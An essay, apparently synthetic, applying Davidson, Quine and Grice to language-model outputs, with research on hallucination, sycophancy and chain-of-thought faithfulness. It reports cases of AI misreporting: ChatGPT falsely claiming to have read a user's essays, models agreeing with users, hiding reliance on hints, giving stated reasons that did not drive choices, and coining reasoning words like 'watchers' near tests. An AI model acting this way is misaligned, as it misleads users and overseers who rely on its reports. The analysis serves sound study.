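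These examples show that a word can have its ordinary meaning when its speaker did not intend to use it, but not that words could have meaning if nobody intended anything. The quiz contestant made her slip while trying to produce an English sentence, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give up their first premise and keep a version of the second. The chess program does not show that meaning is possible without any intentions either, because people built it to play chess. The rule for pronouns is also incomplete, because it identifies who "him" is only once we know whether the sentence reports a reaction or a comparison. A speaker's intention is the obvious candidate for settling which it reports, and Stone and Stojnić would need to find a substitute for that intention in the model's processing. They have evidence of such a substitute for words like "racket", but offer none for relations between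 sentences.

### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions of the people who built language models give the outputs meaning. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and receive automatic messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind when the computer sent it. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so. The essay treats ChatGPT as a system designed to produce true answers to questions. An exact duplicate that came about by accident, like Davidson's Swampman, would produce no truths.

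Stone and Stojnić think this works for the bank but not for chatbots. The bank's programmers decided what the message would say and where the customer's name would go. No designer decided that a chatbot should use "those pieces" to refer to a particular user's essays, and even engineers find it hard to explain why a model produces one sentence rather than another.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object to the view that designers' intentions give a model's text its meaning. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds an identical one as a chatbot. On this view, only Team B's model produces meaningful text, which they find odd. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses a similar case against philosophers who hold that a model's words refer only if it is a chatbot trained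 with human feedback. If a model were already so good that the feedback changed nothing, it would be identical before and after the training, yet its words would refer only afterward.

These objections count against design as the only source of meaning, but design could still play a smaller part. Developers intend people to read a chatbot's output as a human language, and users do read it that way. That general intention could explain what connects the output with the conventions of English rather than those of some other possible language, a question that the discussion of slips of the tongue left open. It could not determine which Samuel a sentence is about, but the prompt and the model's processing of it often can.

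### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald began by defending the idea that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did. Language models mostly produce new sentences, whose meanings cannot be copied whole from an original.

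Lederman and Mahowald build up an answer from simpler machines. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word it prints still refers to what it referred to in the original, but if the words happen to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is an accident, like writing made by the wind. Another machine replaces the name in a human sentence with a different one. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that a modern model similarly preserves intelligibility. It produces sentences people can understand when it is trained on such sentences, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

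Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. But a photocopier is sensitive only to patterns of light and dark, and its copies still have meaning. In both cases, whether the output has meaning depends on whether the process reliably preserves the features that made the original meaningful.

Lederman and Mahowald then found a case that this defence does not cover. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt that ended the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but nobody had called him that before,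 so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use. In a second version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model produced them.

If the model has no intentions, the reference must come from some person's, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources:

| Possible source of the reference | Their objection |
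|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | An identical model built for another purpose would do just as well |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain would then be speaking English |

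They consider readers the most promising source, but doubt that a theory based on readers can include the model and exclude the frog. They also point out that the difficulty would disappear if the model itself had intentions. It would have them according to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

Stone and Stojnić think that the words alone can determine what a text is about. Suppose a friend playing the same game gives this description but has in mind another revolutionary, Paul Barras, about whom he has misremembered the facts. They judge that his text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits Robespierre. This is very close to Wilson's rule, and a reader can identify Marion Starlight much as Wilson's interpreter identified Caesar. The rule failed for "Peano" because the name's history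 outweighed what Luke said about Peano, but a new name has no such history.

The rule again has trouble with ties. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just was born in the eighteenth century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If he and Robespierre fitted equally many of the statements, a reader would want to know which of them the author meant. She could ask a friend who had written the statements, and his answer would normally settle the matter, but it is unclear whether a model's answer would report an earlier choice or make a new one.

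### Reasoning text in an unfamiliar vocabulary

All these defences of ordinary meaning depend on a model using words much as people do. This is less certain for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can drift away from ordinary English without lowering the reward.

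In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) reported such drift in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" recurred in its reasoning in senses that were hard to interpret. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote reasoning that people and other AI systems struggled to follow, but then gave readable answers. When Jose made models answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. But when models attempted the same question repeatedly, their more legible attempts were neither more nor less likely to succeed.

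Koch's substitute for the intention to defer is weakest here, because a reward for correct answers, unlike training on human text, does not keep a model close to established use. The model acquired the word "watchers" along with the word's English history, as the owner of the aardvark acquired "Napoleon", but it may since have put the word to a new use. Stone and Stojnić would treat a successful new use as a new word that looks like the old one. No community of speakers uses the new word, and a dictionary would not give its meaning.

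A reader of this text is therefore in much the same position as Quine's linguist. Suppose that "watchers" tends to appear when a model works on a task that looks like a test. The reader might translate it as "the people checking my work", "the program that marks the answers" or "anyone who may read this". On most occasions all three are present, so the passages fit each translation, just as the speaker's assent fitted both "rabbit" and "rabbit stage".

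She has some advantages over the linguist. She can run the model thousands of times, give it tasks that a program grades and no person sees, and check whether "watchers" still appears. She can also replace the word with one of her translations and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. She can ask the model what the word means, but it will probably reply in ordinary English, and its explanation may not match what produced the reasoning.

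Quine's speakers had a use for "Gavagai", and the linguist had only to find out what it was. A strange word in a chain of thought, however, may be left over from training and have no function. The fall in accuracy that Jose measured suggests that the illegible passages contribute something, but they may contribute only the extra computation that a model performs as it writes more tokens. By Quine's maxim, a translator who finds nonsense should first suspect her translation. A reader who applied this maxim to every odd word in a chain of thought would sometimes attribute meaning to words that have none.

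## What a language model's false statements do to the assumption of truth

Davidson's interpreter worked out what "Es regnet" means from the occasions on which Kurt held it true. To interpret a language model this way, she would need to know which sentences the model holds true, and she can't assume that it holds true every sentence it produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call fluent falsehoods like these hallucinations.

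### Which sentences does a model hold true?

The three dates differ because a chatbot picks its tokens partly at random. Its answers also depend on the role a user gives it. If a user asks it to speak as a medieval astronomer, it will probably say that the sun circles the earth. When an actor says this on stage, we ignore it because we can find out what he says at home. A chatbot that drops the astronomer's role goes back to answering as a helpful assistant, but its developers also trained it to answer that way. An interpreter therefore needs a reason to treat the assistant's statements as better evidence than the astronomer's.

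Users' wishes also affect the answers. Stone and Stojnić describe research in which chatbots praised work more highly when the user was invested in it, gave up correct answers when users challenged them, and repeated users' misconceptions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Post-training probably encourages it, because the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes.

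Sycophancy is harder for an interpreter to deal with than random variation. Suppose Kurt accepted "Es regnet" whenever his companion hoped for rain. His behaviour would be regular, but the interpreter would learn from it about the companion's hopes, not the weather.

The simplest test is to ask the same question many times. If the model gives widely different dates, it has no settled answer about the birthday. But a settled answer may still depend on the role the model is playing or on the user. Users can also make answers vary more or less by changing a setting called temperature, and Millière and Buckner report that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object to repeated sampling as a measure of confidence for this reason.

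An interpreter could instead ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also generated text and may vary as much as the answer did. She could also look at the probabilities the model gives to tokens, which can be informative on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before its reinforcement learning. Roughly speaking, answers to which it gave a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Its calibration was worse afterwards. In ordinary prose, the probability of a token also depends on wording. "Madrid" and "The capital is Madrid" express the same answer but begin with different tokens, so a low probability for one of those tokens need not indicate doubt about the answer.

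Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects this work with radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, but researchers can inspect nearly everything a model computes, so they are closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter. They can train a probe, the kind of program that read the Othello board, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

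Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes in 2024. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from. A probe that was right about "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would therefore tend to be wrong about "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The probes had apparently learned to recognise something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found in Wikipedia.

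To train a probe of this kind, researchers label sentences as true or false. Ideally they would label each sentence by whether the model holds it true, but that is what they are trying to find out, so they label by the facts and assume that the model is mostly right. An interpreter therefore still needs charity to interpret the additional evidence that probes provide. Herrmann and Levinstein also proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model produces. The first two conditions are close to Davidson's correspondence and coherence.

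Interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections. Chalmers also notes that finding a proposition inside a system does not show whether the system treats it as a belief, a goal or a supposition. During the astronomer's speech, a model might represent the sun as circling the earth only as part of the role.

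| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Answers that vary by chance | A stable answer that depends on the role or the user |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model can put into words | The report may be as unreliable as the answer |
| Token probabilities | Confidence among a few fixed options | Confidence in an answer with many possible wordings |
| Probes and interventions | Information that the model stores and uses | Whether the model treats it as true or only supposes it |

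No single test is enough, but together the tests give "holding true" a usable meaning. A model holds a sentence true to the extent that it affirms the sentence across repeated attempts, different wordings, and users with opposing opinions, and relies on it in other answers. The assistant's statements are better evidence than the astronomer's if they stay the same under more of these changes. By this standard, a model may hold it true that Madrid is the capital of Spain but hold nothing true about Kalai's birthday.

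### How often models are wrong, and how often they decline

Measurements of hallucination depend heavily on whether a model may decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared smaller models on whether they could correctly describe people and things.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
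|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *KGHaluBench*, Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% | 3% |
| *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 30% | 31% |

Within each pair, the models gave about the same number of right answers, but one gave at least roughly twice as many wrong answers because it seldom declined to answer. An interpreter who looked only at the answers would find o4-mini right about a quarter of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini right nearly half the time, although both answered about the same number of questions correctly.

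Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. They told the models to answer only if confident, and gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal. Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly but gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of the rest. A model that knows more facts is therefore not necessarily better at recognising which facts it doesn't know.

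Newer models also hallucinate. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent cited papers that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and 31.8 per cent of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references least often, in 10.2 per cent of its responses, but it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated the reference 21.3 per cent of the time.

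The task was unusually hard because the missing reference in 50 of the 69 passages was itself fabricated, so the models had no real source to recall. Evidence on whether web search helps is mixed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that retrieval reduces fabrication without eliminating it, whereas *GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent effect of online search across models.

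### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern connects a person with a birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

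They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, the model loses nine points for a mistake. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model would do better to decline.

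The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini fits this explanation but does not prove it, since the two models differ in other ways. The mathematics does show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, which is a reason not to treat every false answer as a false belief. A student may write a date on an exam because a blank would earn nothing, without holding it true that the event happened then. If a model's invented birthday is a similar guess, Davidson's interpreter should not include it among the sentences she starts from. She would need the tests described above to identify it as a guess, because the model may word its guesses as confidently as its other answers.

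### How much error would matter?

A critic could argue that hallucination shows charity does not apply to language models at all. Davidson held that if we cannot find largely true beliefs in a creature's behaviour, we have no reason to think it is saying anything. Models answer most questions incorrectly on some tests, so an interpreter who assumes they are mostly right seems to ignore the evidence.

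But the critic is generalising from hard questions, because Jackson and colleagues filtered out those that current models found easy. Most people would also do badly on 6,000 specialist questions, and we would not conclude that their words mean nothing. Davidson's principle allows for error against a background of truth, and hallucinations usually have such a background. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that fabricated references often combine real authors with fictitious titles. To produce such a reference, a model has to get a good deal right about who works on a subject and what its papers look like.

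This reply defends reading a model's sentences as mostly true. It does not show that the model believes them, since a critic could say that the background is only more text.

An error rate also means little until we compare it with the rate from guessing. A model that got half of all true-or-false questions wrong would be doing no better than chance, so its answers would give an interpreter no evidence of what its sentences mean. Getting half of all birthdays right, however, would be about 180 times better than chance, and would be strong evidence that the model uses names and dates in the ordinary way. Getting every true-or-false question wrong would also be informative, because an interpreter following Quine should suspect that she has confused the model's words for "true" and "false". A model would defeat interpretation if its answers on a subject had no connection with the facts.

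For the assumption of truth, the pattern of a model's errors matters more than their rate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. People also make more mistakes on subjects they have seldom read about, so an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity would expect this pattern and can allow for it.

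Errors that follow the user's opinions are more damaging. Suppose users discuss 100 true statements and 100 false ones with a chatbot, and endorse half of each group. If the chatbot always agrees with them, it accepts 50 true statements and 50 false ones, so its acceptance is no evidence that a statement is true. Suppose that when users give no opinion, it accepts 95 of the true statements and 5 of the false ones. The interpreter should rely on the answers it gives when users offer no opinion and discount those it gives when they do, just as she discounts what Kurt says about the weather when he is in a room without windows. She could not begin to interpret the chatbot if there were no situation in which its answers were reliable.

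### A reference to a paper that does not exist

An invented reference is a good test of rival accounts of what words refer to. Suppose a chatbot cites a 2019 paper by a real cardiologist in a real journal, but no paper has the cited title, and the identifying number belongs to a paper about teeth. The cardiologist did publish a different paper in that journal in 2019. By Wilson's method of counting, the citation refers to that paper.

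| Detail in the citation | Cardiologist's 2019 paper | Paper about teeth |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Fits | Does not fit |
| Journal | Fits | Does not fit |
| Year | Fits | Does not fit |
| Title | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Identifying number | Does not fit | Fits |
| Number that fit | 3 | 1 |

On accounts that trace words back through their history, the author's name and the journal's name refer as usual, but the citation as a whole refers to nothing, because nobody ever gave a paper that title. The model probably didn't copy the title from somebody else's invention. When Topaz and colleagues gave models passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, the models usually made up different ones. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the fabricated titles in print.

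Topaz and colleagues in effect used a weighted version of Wilson's rule, in which the title counts for most. They classed a citation as fabricated if no paper had its title, even if its author and journal were real. If the title was real, they treated the citation as referring to that paper, even if other details were wrong. One model gave the title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but with an identifying number for an orthodontics paper. They judged this to be a faulty reference to the study of fat tissue, and both simple counting and the history of the title could support that judgement.

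The weighting is sensible, but a citation with a wrong title can still refer to a real paper. A colleague who misremembers a title may have a particular paper in mind, and will recognise it when we show it to her. We could look for something similar in a model by sampling it repeatedly. If the author, journal and findings stayed the same over many attempts while the wording of the title varied, the cardiologist's paper would be a reasonable candidate for what the citation refers to. If all the details changed each time, as the birthdays did, only a coincidence of three details would connect the citation with the cardiologist's paper. The citation would then refer to nothing, and anyone who "corrected" it to that paper would be supplying a source that the model had not found.

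### The essays that ChatGPT had not opened

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT wrote that it would judge the essays by reading them as an editor would. When she sent a link to one, ChatGPT called the piece "stunning", although it had not retrieved the text. Stone and Stojnić use the conversation to argue that critics of chatbots need to take the chatbots' words in their ordinary sense.

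When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It also praised a line about Instagram that it said she had written. She replied that the line was not in her piece.

If we take the words in their ordinary sense, ChatGPT's claims that it had read every essay and that Guinzburg had written the quoted line are both false, and we can explain why they would have misled her. An interpreter could make the first claim true by taking "reading" to mean receiving a link and producing a reply. But the only reason to interpret it this way is that it makes the claim true, and it conflicts with the promise to read as an editor would. The second claim would still be false, because Guinzburg had not written the line in any sense of "written".

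Stone and Stojnić argue that anyone who calls such an answer a hallucination has already taken it to have its ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the reader only pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text, and that the text's falsehood is part of the pretence. Stone and Stojnić find such descriptions cumbersome, but the conversation is consistent with them. It also shows that even a reader who is pretending has to give "reading" its ordinary meaning to discover what went wrong.

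It is harder to say what ChatGPT held true. After Guinzburg objected, it apologised and said that it had been unable to open one of the essays because of the website it was on. It implied that it had read others elsewhere, which was also false. Its account changed as she became more suspicious, but what it had done with the links had not. This pattern, which also makes sycophancy hard to interpret, gives us little reason to say that ChatGPT mistakenly believed it had read the essays. It gives us equally little reason to say that ChatGPT lied, because a liar holds true the opposite of what he says. Guinzburg could establish that the statements were false without settling either question, by comparing the quoted line with her essay.

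## Whether a language model's text can be read as reasoned and relevant

ChatGPT's answers to Guinzburg were often false, but they were easy to follow. They responded to her questions and included reasons. For example, ChatGPT's explanation for not mentioning Madonna or Instagram was that it had never seen those passages. A reader who makes sense of such text assumes that the writer argues validly and is making a point.

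With a person, the assumption of validity covers three expectations that are usually met together. If an engineer argues that a bridge is unsafe, we expect her to give the same verdict when we reword the question, her conclusion to follow from her premises, and her argument to be the reason she thinks the bridge is unsafe. A language model can meet any one of these expectations without meeting the others, so researchers test them separately.

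### Do the answers survive rewording?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several wordings of the same questions, which came from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13, wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the question. People who compared about 1,250 pairs judged the two questions equivalent in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers also turned off random token sampling, so chance could not explain a changed answer.

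Rewording the questions usually moved overall scores by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On the factual test SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent of the questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4 per cent when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings. The two results differed on 13.9 per cent of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On 29.7 per cent of the questions, at least two wordings led to different results. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer.

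Larger models and models that wrote out long reasoning first were more consistent, but none of the 13 was newer than 2025. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23 per cent of their answers without a detectable change in accuracy. By contrast, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that 42 models' responses to open-ended prompts stayed fairly similar when the wording changed. But that study measured overall similarity, and two very similar biographies can give different dates of birth.

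Quine's linguist would first suspect the paraphrases, since one bad paraphrase can make a model look inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions. If holding a sentence true requires affirming it in different wordings, GPT-4.1 had, on these figures, a settled answer to at most about 70 per cent of the SimpleQA questions.

### Are the written arguments valid?

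A model could give the same answer every time and still give bad reasoning for it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes models that often reach correct answers to mathematical problems through flawed reasoning. A reader who sees the right answer may not notice the flaw, or may correct it without realising.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used a program to check proofs so that the assessment would not depend on a reader's generosity. They gave 24 models 15 kinds of task in abstract logic, including writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps. The program ignores minor notation errors and identifies the first real error. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent. No model could solve the hardest tasks.

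Models often wrote a step in a proof but answered that the same inference was invalid when the researchers showed it to them alone. For example, a model might infer "p" from "p or q" halfway through a proof, but answer that this inference is invalid when asked about it directly. L. Jonathan Cohen, who compared people's errors of reasoning to a fluent speaker's ungrammatical sentences, would have called this a lapse. That charitable description has some support, because the models' proofs often had a good overall plan but were carried out badly.

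We call a person's mistake a lapse partly because she withdraws it when she notices it and then keeps to the correction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found models reversing their verdicts partway through an answer. An interpreter therefore needs evidence that a model's rejection of its mistake is more stable than the mistake before she treats the rejection as the model's considered view.

Automated graders sometimes score such arguments too high and sometimes too low. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines a grading program that overscored proofs by more than one point in 10.8 per cent of cases and underscored them by more than one point in 12.2 per cent. The program tended to reward sophisticated methods without checking that they applied. In one case, Gemini built an elaborate argument about paths but never verified, as the proof required, that the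 paths do not cross.

A reader might be able to fill that gap by proving that the paths do not cross, but supplying a missing premise cannot repair every fault. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a mathematician commented that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tried to construct something that cannot exist, according to a result the mathematician found.

### Did the written argument produce the answer?

Even a valid argument may have little to do with why a model gave its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then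 judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

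The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend on how the texts are classified, and another method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent for the same texts. The wording of the hints may also matter, since DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent in an earlier study that used less explicit ones.

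People who read only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A user could therefore receive an argument about chemistry when the reasoning text shows that the model relied on a professor's opinion.

A text that omits the hint isn't always misleading. Small changes to a prompt can change an answer for unrelated reasons, so the hint may not have caused every switch that Young counted. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this might happen, in which a hint slightly biases many steps and its effect builds up without the text mentioning it. The written steps would then lead to the answer, but the hint would explain why the model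 wrote them. Researchers can investigate this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer and altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the model depended on the altered step, it should get the answer wrong.

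Google's Gemma-2-9B did so in only 3.9 per cent of cases on school arithmetic, but in 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning problems. Changing numbers in difficult arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases. A second model showed a similar pattern, while a third, with special training in reasoning, was less likely to follow the error. All three were small, and newer models may behave differently.

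Jia and Mu's experiment shows that when a model recovers the right answer after a step in its written reasoning is altered, the answer did not depend on that step. They conclude that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, which goes a little too far, because the answer could have depended on other steps. Similarly, a student who miscopies a number and still gets the sum right may have looked back at the question, and may have relied on the rest of her working.

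### What happens when a reader repairs the argument

Suppose a user asks which of four drugs is safest and mentions that a professor prefers the second. The model recommends the second drug and argues that it has fewer interactions with other medicines. A charitable reader notices that this doesn't show the drug is safest, so she adds the premise that interactions are the main danger for this patient. The argument is now valid, and she thinks she knows why the model chose the drug.

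If the professor's opinion produced the answer, supplying the missing premise has made her interpretation worse. She will expect the model to give the same answer when the user leaves the professor out, and to change it if the second drug has more interactions. Both predictions may be wrong. A human adviser would often have believed the missing premise without bothering to state it. The premise she supplied for the model may correspond to nothing that affected the answer, and because the argument now looks complete, she has less reason to look for another cause.

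Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such an explanation in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women.

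| Interpretation | Men ahead, women to the side | Women ahead, men to the side |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids active measures when the numbers are equal | Continue | Continue |
| It spares the women | Continue | Swerve |
| What GPT-5.2 chose | Continue | Swerve |

The stated principle is respectable and makes the first choice look well reasoned, but it does not fit the second. The less flattering interpretation, that GPT-5.2 favours women, fits both. Two answers cannot establish that it does so generally, but they do show that its choices were not based on the principle it gave.

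The opposite mistake is to dismiss all reasoning text as unrelated to how the model reached its answer. A reader who did this would ignore the roughly seven in ten texts that acknowledged the hint in Young's experiment. Jia and Mu found that models often follow a wrong step on hard problems, so she would also miss a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. And she might reject a good proof, even though a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can repair a model's proof however she likes, provided she checks the repairs. If she wants to know why the model gave its answer, she needs evidence that the repaired argument is the one that led to it.

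### Does a relevant answer have a purpose behind it?

In Grice's example, a teacher's reference for a philosophy student mentions only his English and attendance, and the reader infers that he is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this only because the teacher knew more than he wrote. If a chatbot wrote the letter from notes that covered only English and attendance, the reader could infer nothing about the student's philosophy from the omission, unless the teacher read the letter and decided to send it as it was. The reader could then draw Grice's conclusion from the teacher's decision, though not from anything the chatbot did.

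Chatbots give relevant answers partly because developers trained them to give responses that people preferred. This explains the relevance without assuming that the model had a purpose in a particular conversation. But it doesn't make every inference from relevance unsound, since children whom adults reward for answering the question still come to say things for a reason. To learn something from a model's choice of words, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen differently if the facts had been different.

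Two cases that Stone and Stojnić discuss show how much outputs can vary in whether they can be read as reasoned and relevant. The journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 for a camp that could take his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. He was right to assume that the camps were on the list because they suited his request. When ChatGPT called Guinzburg's essay "stunning", she could have inferred that it had found something remarkable in the essay, since people normally use such words to express their own response to a work they know. But ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay, so its praise could not have depended on what she wrote.

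A charitable reader can also mistake a model's habit for a purposeful choice. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting a program into MATLAB. The researchers found sine waves in the model's answers to other MATLAB requests, but never when they asked for R or JavaScript. The substitution came from a strong default associated with MATLAB and had nothing to do with this user's needs. A programmer reading the output charitably might still suppose that the model chose a simple curve for testing the program.

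The same researchers found that a model turned what should have been a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. They traced the change to the user's phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they replaced "hooked on" with "love", the story remained a comedy. The model apparently picked up the suggestion of addiction in "hooked", although the user probably meant it lightly. This is evidence that implied meaning can affect what a model writes, but not that the model worked out what the user intended.

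Hong and Roth (2026) used Grice's maxims to design questions for a broader experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions and collected the models' explanations of their answers. They then changed the questions in ways that affect what a listener would take for granted. For example, they might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", or ask about a president after a question that assumed there was a king. People and other AI systems tried to predict each model's new answer, with and without its explanation of the original one.

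The explanations helped both groups. They raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The experiment shows that readers can learn something about how a model handles such changes, but it doesn't directly test whether the model understands implied meaning. "Some birds fly" often suggests that not all do, but a model could answer "yes" to the question about birds whether or not it picked up that suggestion. "Do some mammals have hearts?" would be a better test, because a person might reply "They all do" even though the literal answer is yes.

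### Telling found sense from supplied sense

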